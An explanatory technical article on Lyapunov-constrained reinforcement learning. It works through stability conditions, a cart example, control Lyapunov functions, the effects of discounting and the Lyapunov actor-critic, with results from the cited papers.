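# Lyapunov-constrained reinforcement learning: how the stability function is chosen and what the constraint costs

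## Reinforcement learning, stability and the Lyapunov test

Lyapunov-constrained reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a controller by trial and error while holding it to a mathematical test of stability. In reinforcement learning, a program picks actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and changes its behaviour to increase the total reward. The stability test comes from control theory. Aleksandr Lyapunov, a Russian mathematician, studied when a system governed by differential equations settles back to rest after a disturbance. His test uses a single number computed from the system's current state. If that number is zero at rest, positive everywhere else, and keeps falling as the system runs, the system comes to rest. The test does not require solving the equations of motion, which *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015)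 describes as the strength of the approach.

Kushwaha and Biron (2026) point out in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that reinforcement learning lacks the guarantees of closed-loop stability that control-theoretic methods offer. Lyapunov constraints are meant to supply those guarantees. In a closed loop, the system and its controller run together, and the controller uses each new condition of the system to make its next decision.

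### A cart on a track

Take a cart on a straight track. Its position p is the distance in metres from a marked spot, its velocity is v, and ten times a second a controller chooses an acceleration u:

p(next) = p + 0.1v
v(next) = v + 0.1u

The pair (p, v) is the *state*, u is the *action*, and the target is the cart at rest at the origin, p = 0 and v = 0. An action changes the velocity immediately but the position only one step later.

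A *policy* is a rule that turns states into actions, such as u = −p − 2v, which pushes the cart back towards the spot and brakes it in proportion to its speed. Kushwaha and Biron define the term more broadly, as a map from each state to a probability distribution over actions; a fixed rule is the special case with no randomness. After each step the controller receives a reward, such as −p². The *return* is the sum of all rewards from the start of a run, with later ones scaled down, r(0) + γr(1) + γ²r(2) + …, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. Learning means searching for the policy with the highest expected return.

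Many of the algorithms in this field split the work between two learned functions. The *actor* is the policy itself, usually a neural network. The *critic* is an estimate of the long-run reward or cost that follows from a state or an action. Training fits the critic to the rewards that the cart actually collects, then shifts the actor towards actions with better estimates. (The literature writes V both for a critic of this kind and for a Lyapunov function. Here V always means the second.)

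A policy can achieve the maximum return without stabilising the cart. Suppose the reward is 1 whenever the cart is within a centimetre of the spot and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, which is the return for a cart parked on the spot. Suppose instead that the cart starts half a centimetre to the left, moving right at 0.1 metres per second, under the policy u = −20v. Each step reverses the velocity, so the cart moves back and forth between −0.5 and +0.5 centimetres forever, and its return is also 100.

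A better reward, such as one that penalizes p² + v², would break that tie. But expected return is also an average over starting states, so a policy can score well despite rare failures. If one policy has a cost of 10 from every start, and another has a cost of 9 from 99 of every 100 starts and 100 from the remaining one because the cart never settles, the second has the lower average cost, 9.91. Discounting can also hide instability because it gives less weight to later failures.

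### What a falling V proves

Fix a policy, and the next state depends only on the present one: x(next) = f(x), with the target at x = 0. Lyapunov's conditions in discrete time are then

- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region;
- V(f(x)) < V(x) at every state in the region except the target.

The last of these is the *decrease condition*. *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) also requires V to be continuous and f to be locally Lipschitz, which means that around any state, one step can stretch the distance between two nearby points by at most a fixed factor.

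"Stable" has three meanings. In the weakest, for any tolerance, every trajectory that starts close enough to the target stays within that tolerance forever. *Asymptotic stability* also requires the state to converge to the target. Sontag's *Stability and Stabilization* describes this as small overshoot plus attraction, so a system that always returns to the target but first moves far away after a slight nudge does not qualify. *Exponential stability* also limits how slowly the state converges. Its distance from the target after t steps must be at most a constant times ρ^t times the starting distance, for some ρ below 1.

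Each meaning of stability needs its own condition on V. If V never rises, only the weakest meaning is guaranteed. For example, if x(next) = −x and V = x², the state flips sign forever, so V never changes and the state does not converge. The shuttling cart fails to converge for the same reason. A V that never rises is still enough for convergence if no run, apart from resting at the target, can stay forever among states where V does not change from one step to the next. Bof and colleagues also state this condition, which is a corollary of LaSalle's theorem. The sign-flipping example does not meet it, because V stays constant from every state.

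A strict decrease in V gives convergence. V falls and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the state would stay in a closed, bounded shell that excludes the target. The drop per step is continuous and positive on that shell, so it has a smallest value there. Once V came within that smallest drop of c, the next step would take it below c, which contradicts c being the limit, so c must be zero.

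Convergence can be very slow even when V falls at every step. An example is x(next) = x/√(1 + x²), again with V = x². Here 1/V(next) = 1/V(now) + 1, so starting from x = 1, V is 1/(1 + t) after t steps, and x is still about 0.1 after a hundred steps.

To get a rate, one demands a *margin* η between 0 and 1, the fraction of V that each step must remove:

V(next) ≤ (1 − η)V(now).

Apply this twice and V(2) ≤ (1 − η)V(1) ≤ (1 − η)²V(0). Apply it t times and V(t) ≤ (1 − η)^t V(0).

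This geometric rate applies to V, not necessarily to the state. Kellett notes that any Lyapunov function can be rescaled into one that decays geometrically, even when the system is slow. In the creeping example, if V is replaced by W = exp(−1/x²), with W(0) = 0, every step divides W by e, a 63% reduction, while x approaches zero as slowly as before. This is possible because W is extremely flat near zero. Kellett adds that the state also converges geometrically if V lies between two multiples of the squared distance to the target.

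The cart passes on all counts with the policy u = −p − 2v and the function V = p² + (p + v)². Substituting the equations of motion gives

V(now) − V(next) = 0.19p² + 0.18pv + 0.18v² = 0.09V(now) + 0.01p² + 0.09v².

The last two terms are never negative, so each step reduces V by at least 9% from any state. After fifty steps, or five seconds, less than 1% of the initial V remains. Since V lies between 0.38 and 2.62 times p² + v², the distance from the target in the (p, v) plane after t steps is at most 2.62 × 0.954^t times its initial value.

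### Where the guarantee holds

For most systems, V falls only in some region around the target, so one must determine which starting states are safe. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. It is usually impossible to compute exactly, but one can compute a *sublevel set*, the set of all states where V is at most some constant c.

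If a sublevel set, the states where V is at most c, is closed and bounded, and V decreases at every step from a state in it, then a run that starts in the set stays there, because each new value of V is lower than the last and so still at most c. The decrease condition continues to hold, so V goes to zero and the state goes to the target. Every state in the sublevel set therefore belongs to the region of attraction.

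The choice of a sublevel set matters because a run can leave a box even if V decreases everywhere inside it. Suppose the cart's analysis covers positions and velocities between −1 and 1. From p = 0.95 and v = 1, the policy above lowers V from 4.71 to 4.18 but moves the cart to p = 1.05, where the analysis guarantees nothing.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on software that proves inequalities over such boxes, includes the repair in its test. The test requires that, from every state in the box where V is below a threshold, V falls by the margin and the next state is also in the box. If the test passes, the part of the box where V is below the threshold is inside the region of attraction.

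In continuous time, a state must cross a set's boundary to leave the set, and *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) proves the corresponding result for sublevel sets. In discrete time, a state can jump past the boundary in a single step. Bof and colleagues' proof of the basic stability theorem does not account for this. It infers that the state stays in a small ball from the decrease in V alone, but the state could jump to a distant point where V is also low. The theorem still holds, because continuity of f repairs the argument for states that start close enough to the target. *Total stability and integral action for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) constructs a system with a valid, continuous Lyapunov function whose every sublevel set contains points with no path between them inside the set.

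A sublevel set may also be much smaller than the region of attraction that contains it. Suppose the cart's motor is limited to accelerations between −1 and 1. The calculation above holds as long as the policy's output stays within those limits, and the largest sublevel set where it does is V ≤ 0.2. Yet a cart at rest one metre from the spot, with V = 2, also converges, because the policy's output stays within the limits along the way.

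### Finding V, and checking it

Unlike the functions discussed so far, a *control Lyapunov function* (CLF) is defined for the system before a policy is chosen. A function V is a CLF if, at every state in the region other than the target, at least one allowed action lowers V. A policy that always picks such an action meets the decrease condition.

The obvious candidate for the cart, V = p² + v², is not a CLF. If the cart is at rest at p = 1, its next position is 1 whatever the controller does, and its next velocity is 0.1u, so V becomes 1 + 0.01u². V therefore stays the same if u = 0 and increases for any other u. The function p² + (p + v)² avoids this problem because its cross term is negative when the cart is moving towards the spot, so the function can decrease before the position changes. With no limit on u, it is a CLF everywhere, as the policy u = −p − 2v shows.

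Do suitable functions exist in general? Largely yes, and the results that establish this go by the name of *converse theorems*: they start from stability and deduce a V. For exponentially stable systems with smooth dynamics, Bof and colleagues give the construction explicitly. Let V(x) be the sum of squared distances from the target over the next N states of the run, starting with x itself. One step later the sum has lost its first term and gained a new one at the far end, so

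V(next) − V(now) = (squared distance after N steps) − (squared distance now).

If N is large enough that the state is sure to be closer after N steps, the right-hand side is negative. For the cart, the bound of 2.62 × 0.954^t makes N = 21 sufficient. However, writing V down requires knowing the future of every run, and choosing N requires a convergence rate, which V was supposed to establish.

Artstein proved the best-known existence result for CLFs in 1983: a continuous-time system in which the controls enter linearly has a differentiable CLF if and only if it has a stabilising feedback rule that is locally Lipschitz away from the target. The proof was non-constructive. Sontag gave an explicit formula for the feedback in 1989, but it requires a known CLF.

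Some systems have no well-behaved feedback rule that stabilises them. Sontag's example is a shopping cart, which can be driven to any position and heading but cannot slide sideways. No feedback rule that is locally Lipschitz away from the target and continuous at the target can stabilise it. Standard neural-network policies are rules of this kind, so in continuous time no amount of training would make them stabilise the cart. For discrete time, Kellett reports a more favourable existence result: under continuity conditions, if each state has a sequence of actions that brings it to the target without excessive overshoot, then a smooth CLF exists, with an action at every state that cuts V to at most 1/e of its value.

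None of this provides a V for a new robot, and Kellett says plainly that finding one is the difficult part of Lyapunov's method. In practice, a proposed function is a *candidate*. It becomes a *certificate* once someone shows that it meets the conditions on a stated region, for a stated system and policy. A policy can be stable even if a candidate fails the test. For example, the policy u = −p − 2v is exponentially stable, but the candidate p² + v² rises from 1 to 1.01 on the first step from rest at p = 1.

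The decrease condition is hard to check because it covers infinitely many states and a learning algorithm visits only finitely many. A spot check can easily miss a violation, as the same failed guess, V = p² + v², shows. Under that policy, V rises only when v/p lies between about −0.12 and 0.24, which is 11% of the directions in the (p, v) plane. If ten states are drawn at random from a disc around the target, there is a 30% chance that V falls at all ten. In two dimensions, taking more samples soon reveals the violation. With a neural network for V and a dozen state variables, the region where V rises can be far smaller than 11%, so Li and colleagues use software that bounds the change in V over whole boxes of states and splits any box where the bound is too loose to show whether V falls.

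## Candidates taken from physics and expert knowledge

The oldest way to get a candidate is for an engineer to write one down. For a mechanical system, the usual choice is energy, because friction and brakes reduce it. Distance from the target is another natural choice. If the system behaves almost linearly near the target, engineers often use a *quadratic form*, a weighted sum of squares and products of the state variables. They get the weights by solving the Riccati matrix equation.

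### Two candidates for the cart

For the cart, V = p² + v² is both the squared distance from the target in the (p, v) plane and twice the energy of a unit mass on a unit spring. As the previous section showed, no action lowers V when the cart is at rest at p = 1. This is because a force changes energy only by doing work, and a force on a motionless cart does no work.

Now add a cross term, V = p² + pv + v². From rest at p = 1 the next state is (1, 0.1u), so

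V(next) − V(now) = 0.1u + 0.01u².

This is negative for any u between −10 and 0. The best choice, u = −5, cuts V from 1 to 0.75.

Completing the square settles the other states:

V(next) = (v(next) + p(next)/2)² + 0.75p(next)².

The controller cannot affect p(next), but with unlimited actions it can set v(next) to any value. Choosing −p(next)/2 removes the first term and leaves 0.75(p + 0.1v)². The drop in V is then

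V(now) − 0.75(p + 0.1v)² = 0.25p² + 0.85pv + 0.9925v²,

which is positive everywhere except at the origin, because 0.85² is less than 4 × 0.25 × 0.9925. So this V is a CLF everywhere, and the best action always removes at least 9% of it.

For V = p² + cpv + v², the same calculation gives a worst-case ratio V(next)/V(now) of 1.01 − 0.1c under the best action. So c must exceed 0.1 for V to fall in the worst case, and it must be below 2 to keep V positive. If c is negative, V can also fall from rest at p = 1, but only if the controller pushes the cart away from the spot, and at some other states no action lowers V.

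These results assume unlimited actions. The rule that removes the first term is u = −5p − 10.5v, which gives an acceleration of −15.5 at p = 1, v = 1. If the motor can only produce accelerations between −1 and 1, full braking from that state leads to (1.1, 0.9) and raises V from 3 to 3.01, and weaker braking raises it further. V is therefore no longer a CLF everywhere, but it is still one on the sublevel set V ≤ 2.5.

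The cart can still recover from (1, 1). Ten steps of full braking bring it to rest at p = 1.55, where V is 2.40, and from there V can fall to zero. But a learner that must lower V at every step has no permitted action at (1, 1), even though a good policy exists.

Limits on the actions also cap how fast V can decrease. Full acceleration from rest removes 9% of V at one metre from the target but only 1% at ten metres, because the largest possible drop grows with distance while V grows with its square. A requirement that V fall by a fixed percentage therefore becomes impossible to meet far from the target. *Concave Comparison Functions for Accelerating Constrained Lyapunov Decay* (Fan, Pan and Werner, 2025) shows that, when actions are limited and the controls enter the system linearly, making the required decrease a concave function of V guarantees faster decay than making it linear or convex.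 A fixed percentage is the linear case, whereas with a concave function the required percentage falls as V grows.

### Making every available action safe

Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, require every action available to the learner to lower V, whereas a CLF guarantees only that at least one does. The system therefore reaches the target even while the learner explores at random or follows a half-trained policy. Their proofs assume nothing about how the learner works.

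They write L for the Lyapunov function and T for a target set, with L positive everywhere outside T. Their theorem for deterministic systems assumes that every available action from every state outside T either brings the system into T or lowers L by at least a fixed amount Δ. The system then enters T within L/Δ steps, rounded up, where L is the value at the starting state. If it were still outside after that many steps, L would have fallen to zero or below, which is impossible outside T. From L = 2 with Δ = 0.3, for example, the system needs at most seven steps.

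The other theorem allows for noise and for a learner that sometimes picks a bad action. It assumes that L never exceeds some ceiling U outside T. At every step the learner must have a probability of at least q, whatever happened before, of choosing a suitable action, and such an action must have a probability of at least p of entering T or lowering L by Δ. Let n be U/Δ rounded up. A run of n successes is certain to reach T, and any n steps have at least a (pq)^n chance of being such a run. The chance that the system is still outside T after m blocks of n steps is therefore at most

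(1 − (pq)^n)^m,

which goes to zero as m grows. The system reaches T with probability 1, but without a fixed deadline.

### Swinging up a pendulum

Perkins and Barto tried the method on four simulated problems. The simplest is a pendulum that starts hanging at rest and must reach a near-upright, near-stationary position as fast as possible. Its motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the controller has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. With θ as the angle from upright and ω as the angular velocity, the mechanical energy is

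E = 1 + cos θ + ω²/2.

The pendulum's mechanical energy, E, is 2 when the pendulum is upright and at rest. From any other state with E = 2, the pendulum coasts up towards upright with the motor off. The task therefore reduces to raising E to 2, and L = 2 − E serves as the Lyapunov function.

A torque u raises E at the rate ωu, so the motor should push in the direction of motion. As with the cart, this rate is zero whenever the pendulum changes direction, because ω is then zero. Perkins and Barto address this by making each action last one second. They also halve the torque near angles where it would balance gravity, so that the pendulum cannot stay at low speed. They prove that E then rises by at least a fixed amount per action from any starting state.

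Holding each action for longer also helps the cart. From rest at p = 1, holding u = −0.4 for ten steps (one second) lowers the rejected candidate p² + v² from 1 to 0.83. But from p = 1, v = 0.55, no constant acceleration lowers that candidate over one second.

The pendulum experiments compared four sets of actions. One contained only energy-raising laws, at full or half torque. Another added constant torques in either direction, which can lower the energy. The remaining two dropped the energy-raising laws, and one of these also replaced the rule of coasting once E reaches 2 with a linear balancing controller. Each set had 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials, alternating with test trials with learning and exploration off. A trial timed out after 900 seconds.

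| Actions available | First 10 tests reaching the goal | Mean time, first 10 tests | Mean time, last 1,000 tests | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-raising only | 100% | 25.4 s | 21.0 s | 35.2 s |
| Energy-raising and constant torques | 96.0% | 70.7 s | 19.8 s | timed out |
| Constant torques only | 82.4% | 222 s | 19.5 s | timed out |
| Constant torques and linear balancing, no coasting rule | 50.4% | 584 s | 18.7 s | timed out |

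Only the learner restricted to energy-raising actions succeeded in every trial. The learner that could also choose constant torques sometimes timed out in tests. During learning, it was guaranteed to succeed eventually because random exploration sometimes selected an energy-raising action. The theorem uses q for the minimum probability of choosing such an action. Perkins and Barto set q to their exploration rate of 0.1, but the safe figure is 0.05 when only two of the four actions raise energy. Any positive q satisfies the theorem, but the time limit it implies is too loose to be useful in practice. With pq = 0.05 and five successes needed, the guaranteed chance per block is about one in 3.2 million, whereas the longest learning trial took 80.9 seconds.

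The constraint also slowed the restricted learner, which took 21.0 seconds after training, compared with 19.8 for the learner that also had constant torques. Energy rises slowly near a turning point, so a learner can save time by pushing against the motion, which turns the pendulum round quickly and lets it spend more time at high speed. The restricted learner could not do this, because it briefly lowers E. The 18.7 seconds in the last row is a less direct comparison, because that learner could also keep accelerating where the others had to coast.

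### Noise and a robot arm

In another of the four problems, random disturbances push the pendulum and the learner must keep it near upright for as much of a 999-second trial as possible. One learner had controllers that use energy to bring the pendulum back up, while the other had only constant torques and zero torque. In the first ten tests, the pendulum spent 287 seconds away from upright with the energy-based controllers and 925 without them. By the end, those times had fallen to 193 and 203 seconds, a borderline difference, so the restriction did no visible harm here. This is probably because the energy-based controllers left the choice of torque open near upright, where the learner needed it most.

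The design of the controllers helped in this problem, but the formal guarantee added little, because noise eventually brings the pendulum upright under any controller, including one that does nothing.

The other two problems use a simulated three-joint arm, with and without noise. Perkins and Barto choose torques that cancel gravity and the forces between joints, so each joint behaves like the cart in continuous time. A standard linear design then gives a base controller and a quadratic L that this controller lowers. They add faster and gentler controllers, and two that fold the arm so it swings round its first joint with less torque. These do not always lower L. In the constrained version, the base controller takes over whenever one of them fails to lower L fast enough, or when L is already small.

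Cost here combines distance from the goal with torque. Without noise, the constrained learner's cost averaged 445 over its first ten rounds of tests, compared with 2,219 for the unconstrained learner. The highest cost in a single test was 2,412 for the constrained learner and 244,510 for the unconstrained one. After training, the unconstrained learner had the lower cost, at 284 compared with 320, and both did better than the base controller alone, at 434. With noise, the final costs were 327 for the constrained learner and 308 for the unconstrained one.

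Those final figures come from tests with exploration turned off. In the last learning trials, where one action in ten was still random, the average cost was 353 with the constraint and 442 without it. The constraint therefore lowered the average cost as well as the worst case during exploration, which is the relevant comparison for a robot that keeps exploring in service.

Before presenting any results, Perkins and Barto acknowledged that the restriction may rule out other satisfactory behaviour that has a lower cost. On the arm without noise, the restriction raised the trained policy's cost by about 13%. They expected the guarantees to be worth this loss where a suitable function is available.

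### Earlier versions of the idea

Singh, Barto and colleagues had already restricted the actions in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (1993), using knowledge of the task to build a set that reduced failures during exploration. Perkins and Barto describe each action as a mixture of the downhill directions of two Lyapunov functions. They say every mixture avoided collisions, but warn that mixing two functions does not generally preserve the guarantees of either.

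Perkins, Engelbrecht and Barto (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, tested how much freedom a learner can have on a similar pendulum task. In their strictest design, the learner had to lower L at every step. A looser design let the learner hold L constant but not raise it, and handed control to a known stabilising controller at random steps. The loosest let the learner do anything between handovers. All three reach the target with probability 1, but the loosest does not guarantee that the system stays inside a sublevel set, because L may rise between handovers.

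The least constrained design performed worst at the start of training but best by the end. Its final times improved as the learner controlled more of the steps, reaching about 6% better than the stabilising controller alone. Perkins and colleagues suggest raising the learner's share towards 100% during training, which would keep the guarantee on each trial while removing the constraint in the limit.

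### Building V for larger systems from smaller parts

A drone model with ten variables is harder to analyse by hand than a pendulum. In *Decomposing Control Lyapunov Functions for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, López and Fridovich-Keil (2024) split such a system into parts, compute a control Lyapunov function for each part and add them together.

For each part they use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a numerical method for finding the best achievable outcome from every state. They take a measure of distance from the target, multiply its value at time t by e^(γt), and find the controls that minimize the largest value this product reaches during the run. V is that minimum. If V is finite, then under those controls the distance at time t is at most Ve^(−γt), so it shrinks exponentially. The computation becomes intractable above about five state variables. On a grid with 50 points per variable,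 five variables need about 300 million points and ten need about 10^17.

The parts may share state variables, but the dynamics of each part must not depend on variables found only in another. If the parts have separate controls, the sum W = V1 + V2 is a CLF whenever V1 and V2 are, because the controller can lower each term independently. If they share a control, López and Fridovich-Keil have to assume that at every state one action lowers both terms.

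That assumption can fail, as it does for two carts that always receive the same acceleration u, one at rest at p = 1 and the other at rest at p = −1. If each cart's function is p² + pv + v², lowering the first requires a negative u and lowering the second requires a positive u. The sum of the two functions changes by 0.02u², so no action lowers it. Each cart can be stabilised alone, but the pair cannot, because a shared acceleration never changes the gap between them.

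López and Fridovich-Keil use W to shape the learning objective and do not impose it as a constraint. They take this method from Westenbroek, Castaneda and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Design for Robust and Efficient Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, who add a term based on an approximate CLF to the cost. At each step the learner pays the ordinary cost plus W(next) − W(now), so lowering W earns a discount. Summed over a run with discount factor γ, the extra terms come to

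−W(0) + (1 − γ)[W(1) + γW(2) + γ²W(3) + …],

where W(t) is the value after t steps. The starting value W(0) does not depend on the policy. The rest is a running penalty on W whose weight, 1 − γ, is 0.01 at γ = 0.99 and 0.15 at γ = 0.85. A policy may still raise W if the ordinary cost makes that worthwhile.

The experiments combined W with soft actor-critic, a standard actor-critic algorithm, and compared the data each version needed to learn a good policy.

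| System | State variables | Variables in each part | Data with W | Data without W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-speed car | 3 | 2 and 2 | under 12,000 steps | 30,000 steps |
| Lunar lander | 6 | 4 and 4 | about 700 episodes | about 3,000 episodes |
| Drone landing | 10 | 4, 4 and 2 | about 1,500 s | over 3,600 s |

The car is small enough to analyse as a whole, and a function computed on all three variables did no better than the sum. The car and the lander have shared controls, so they depend on the unproved assumption, while the drone's parts have separate controls. All the data came from simulation, with four or five random seeds per system. The versions with W also used lower discount factors (0.85 to 0.9, compared with 0.97 to 0.99), so the comparison does not separate the effect of W from the effect of the discount factor. López and Fridovich-Keil present the lower discount factor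 as a benefit of the method, since planning over a shorter horizon generally takes less data.

Shaping can lead to stability under extra conditions. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers continuous-time problems with costs built from a CLF. Let J be the lowest achievable discounted cost from a state, r the discount rate and ℓ the cost per unit time. Along an optimal run, J changes at the rate rJ − ℓ. If ℓ is always at least (r + λ)J for some positive λ, then J falls at a rate of at least λJ, and so decays exponentially. This proves stability for the exact optimal policy, which a trained network only approximates.

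### When to design V by hand

Designing the Lyapunov function by hand is the best choice when engineers know the equations of motion, the task is to reach a target and stay there, and failures during training are expensive. The stability guarantee then holds from the first trial, before the learner has collected any data. A simple energy or quadratic function takes very little computation to evaluate.

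The same knowledge makes learning on the real system less necessary. Perkins and Barto point out that anyone who knows the dynamics can train in simulation, where failures do no damage. Learning on the real system is most justified when the system differs from its model, but that difference can also invalidate the guarantee. Perkins and Barto conjecture that a single Lyapunov function valid for a family of systems would let a learner adapt safely to whichever of those systems it controls.

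More variables make the design itself harder. A quadratic form in twelve variables has 78 coefficients, and one badly chosen cross term can spoil a candidate, as in the cart example. Numerical methods remove some of the guesswork, but *Learning to Stabilize High-dimensional Unknown Systems Using Lyapunov-guided Exploration* (2023) notes that established methods for computing CLFs need known dynamics, and that their number of decision variables grows exponentially with system size. Decomposition postpones that growth only for systems that split into small enough parts, and López and Fridovich-Keil's method still needs an accurate model to find the split.

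## Using the value function or critic as the candidate

An actor-critic learner already trains a critic to estimate future cost, which is large at bad states and small at good ones. Under the right conditions, the exact future cost is a Lyapunov function, so the critic can serve as the candidate and nobody has to design one by hand.

### Why the total cost falls

Use a cost c(x) in place of a reward, zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and leave out discounting. Let J(x), the policy's *value function*, be the total cost of a run that starts at x. That total is the cost of the present step plus the total from the next state on:

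J(x) = c(x) + J(next), so J(next) − J(x) = −c(x).

J therefore falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step. If J is finite and continuous, it meets all of Lyapunov's conditions. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) gets the candidates for its experiments this way. The formula printed in the paper has its inequality reversed. It has J(x) as at most J(next), but positive costs make J(x) the larger.

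For the cart, take the cost p² + v² and the policy u = −p − 2v. The total cost is then

J = 15.53p² + 10.56pv + 5.55v².

The cost itself failed earlier as a candidate under this policy. On the first step from rest at p = 1, the cost rises but J falls from 15.53 to 14.53. Summing future costs produces the cross term that an engineer would otherwise have to add by hand. J falls by at least 5.6% on every step, from any state.

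The cost has to be positive at every state except the target. If it were p² alone, it would be zero whenever the cart passed through the target position while still moving, and J would not change on that step. Convergence would then depend on the weaker condition from LaSalle's theorem.

The same J also works as a Lyapunov function for the next policy. When the cost also depends on the action, the new policy can pick the action u that minimises c(x, u) + J(next), where J still comes from the old policy. The old action makes this sum equal to J(x), so the new action makes it at most J(x). Each step under the new policy therefore lowers J by at least that step's cost, so an exact critic is enough to certify the improved policy before it is run.

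This argument requires an initial policy that already stabilises the system, since otherwise J is usually infinite. It also requires an exact J, but a trained critic only estimates it. If the critic is off by up to ε at any state, it changes by at most −c(x) + 2ε in one step, so it is guaranteed to fall only where the cost c(x) exceeds 2ε. On the cart, an error of 0.01 leaves a disc of radius 0.14 around the target in which the critic may rise. Proving convergence all the way to the target requires an error that shrinks along with the cost.

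### What discounting changes

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount future costs, which keeps J finite even for many policies that never settle. With a discount factor γ the relation becomes J(x) = c(x) + γJ(next), and rearranging it gives

J(next) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − c(x)] / γ.

So J falls only where c(x) > (1 − γ)J(x), that is, where the present cost is above a weighted average of the present cost and all later ones. The weights are (1 − γ)γ^t, which add up to 1. If the cost has to rise before it can fall, J can rise even under a good policy.

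With γ = 0.5, the value function of the cart's policy is about 2.00p² + 0.13pv + 1.49v², and from rest at p = 1 it rises from 2.0016 to 2.0032. The policy is still exponentially stable, but its value function can no longer serve as a Lyapunov function. Persistent noise also tends to make J rise near the target, because the current cost there is below its long-run average.

A finite J can also belong to a system that diverges. Take x(next) = 1.004x with cost x² and γ = 0.99. Then

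J(x) = x² / (1 − 0.99 × 1.004²) ≈ 484x².

This function is smooth, zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and a critic could learn it easily. But the state grows 54-fold in a thousand steps. Checking the inequality above does reveal the problem, since (1 − γ)J is about 4.84x² and the cost is only x². At γ = 0.99, J stays finite for any growth below about 0.5% per step, so a critic's convergence is not evidence of stability.

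Even an optimal policy can still let the state diverge when future costs are discounted. With a control input added, the same system becomes x(next) = 1.004x + u. If the cost per step is x² + 1,000,000u², the optimal policy at γ = 0.99 applies so little control that the state still grows by 0.36% per step. Without discounting, the optimal policy for the same cost shrinks the state by 0.41% per step. Discounting gives the distant costs of divergence too little weight to justify the control needed to prevent it.

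De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, study this effect for linear systems with quadratic costs. They note that the optimal J is a Lyapunov function for an altered system, in which each next state is multiplied by √γ. In the example without control, this reduces the growth factor per step from 1.004 to 0.999, so the altered system converges even though the real one does not.

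The main example has two state variables, and the optimal policy fails to stabilise it when the discount factor γ is between 0.02 and 0.12. The uncontrolled system is already stable, and a policy with γ near zero barely acts, so the system stays stable. At slightly higher values, the policy acts more but gives too little weight to later steps. Above 0.12, the policy stabilises the system again.

Tests based on J cover only part of this range. The condition c > (1 − γ)J holds at every state only for γ of 0.97 or more. De Brusse and colleagues prove a looser test, with an extra term for the effect of the controls, that works for γ of 0.30 or more. They also show that the policy is stabilising exactly when some quadratic correction turns γJ into a Lyapunov function. This condition covers the whole range, but finding the correction amounts to finding a new Lyapunov function.

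In 2017, Romain Postoyan and colleagues analysed the stability of nonlinear systems under discounted optimal control. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Control With Stability Guarantee*, say the stability result holds when the discount factor is close enough to 1. They object that the result applies to the optimal policy, which training with deep networks can rarely be shown to reach.

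The conclusion is weaker when disturbances are random. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves recurrence, meaning that the state keeps coming back to a neighbourhood of the target. Proving this for a wider set of starting states or a smaller neighbourhood may require a discount factor closer to 1.

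### The Lyapunov actor-critic

Han and colleagues try to avoid needing an optimal policy by making the decrease condition part of training. Their Lyapunov actor-critic (LAC) needs no model of the system. The cost is the expected distance of the next state from the target in a stabilising task, and the distance between the tracked variables and a reference signal in a tracking task.

The critic L(s, a) takes a state and an action, and its output is the sum of squares of a neural network's outputs, so it can never be negative. That does not make it positive away from the target, as Lyapunov's conditions require. Training pulls L towards one of two quantities. One is the discounted value: the present cost plus γ times the critic at the next state, read from a slowly updated copy of the network. (The printed formula takes the largest such value over the next actions.)

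The other is the sum of costs over the next N steps, estimated from data. This is the construction from the converse theorem, and the discount condition does not apply to it because the sum is undiscounted.

LAC stores every step as a record of the state s, the action a, the cost c and the next state s′. The actor must then satisfy

average of [L(s′, a′) − L(s, a) + α₃c] ≤ 0,

where a′ is the action that the current actor would take at s′, and α₃ is a positive constant that sets how fast L has to fall. The average runs over the stored steps. A second constraint keeps the policy random enough to explore.

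A Lagrangian penalty enforces the decrease. Its weight rises while the average is above zero and falls while the average is below zero, but the weight never becomes negative. Each update changes the actor to lower L(s′, a′). L(s, a) is computed with the stored action so that the actor cannot satisfy the constraint by raising L at the current state.

The actor's objective in LAC has no separate term for return. LAC performs well only because L estimates future cost, so a policy that lowers L also tends to lower total cost.

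Han and colleagues tested LAC in simulation on a pole-balancing cart, several robots and two gene networks where the controller must make a protein's concentration follow a reference. They trained it ten times per task with randomly initialized neural networks and compared it mainly with soft actor-critic (SAC). On four tasks the two methods reached similar costs at similar speed. On the gene networks SAC sometimes found no working policy, and on a four-legged robot it converged to a worse policy than LAC did.

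Han and colleagues ran the trained policies from 20 random starts in the gene networks. Every LAC run converged to the reference, while the SAC runs diverged or kept oscillating around it. LAC also worked with changed pole lengths and gene parameters under which SAC failed, even though they had discarded the SAC policies that failed to converge in training. The two algorithms have different actor objectives, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of the decrease condition.

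The choice of candidate affected robustness more than cost. On the cart-pole task, Han and colleagues tried sums over 5, 10, 15 and 20 steps and the full value function. All reached comparable costs, but with longer horizons the pole fell more often after a sudden push of 80 to 150 newtons.

### What an average decrease proves

Lyapunov's condition is a separate inequality at every state, and Han and colleagues' theorem puts a single average in its place. If L lies between two positive multiples of the cost, and

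average of [L(next) − L(now)] ≤ −α₃ × average cost,

then, according to the theorem, the expected cost goes to zero from every start in a stated region. This is a claim about convergence alone; it does not limit how far the state strays first.

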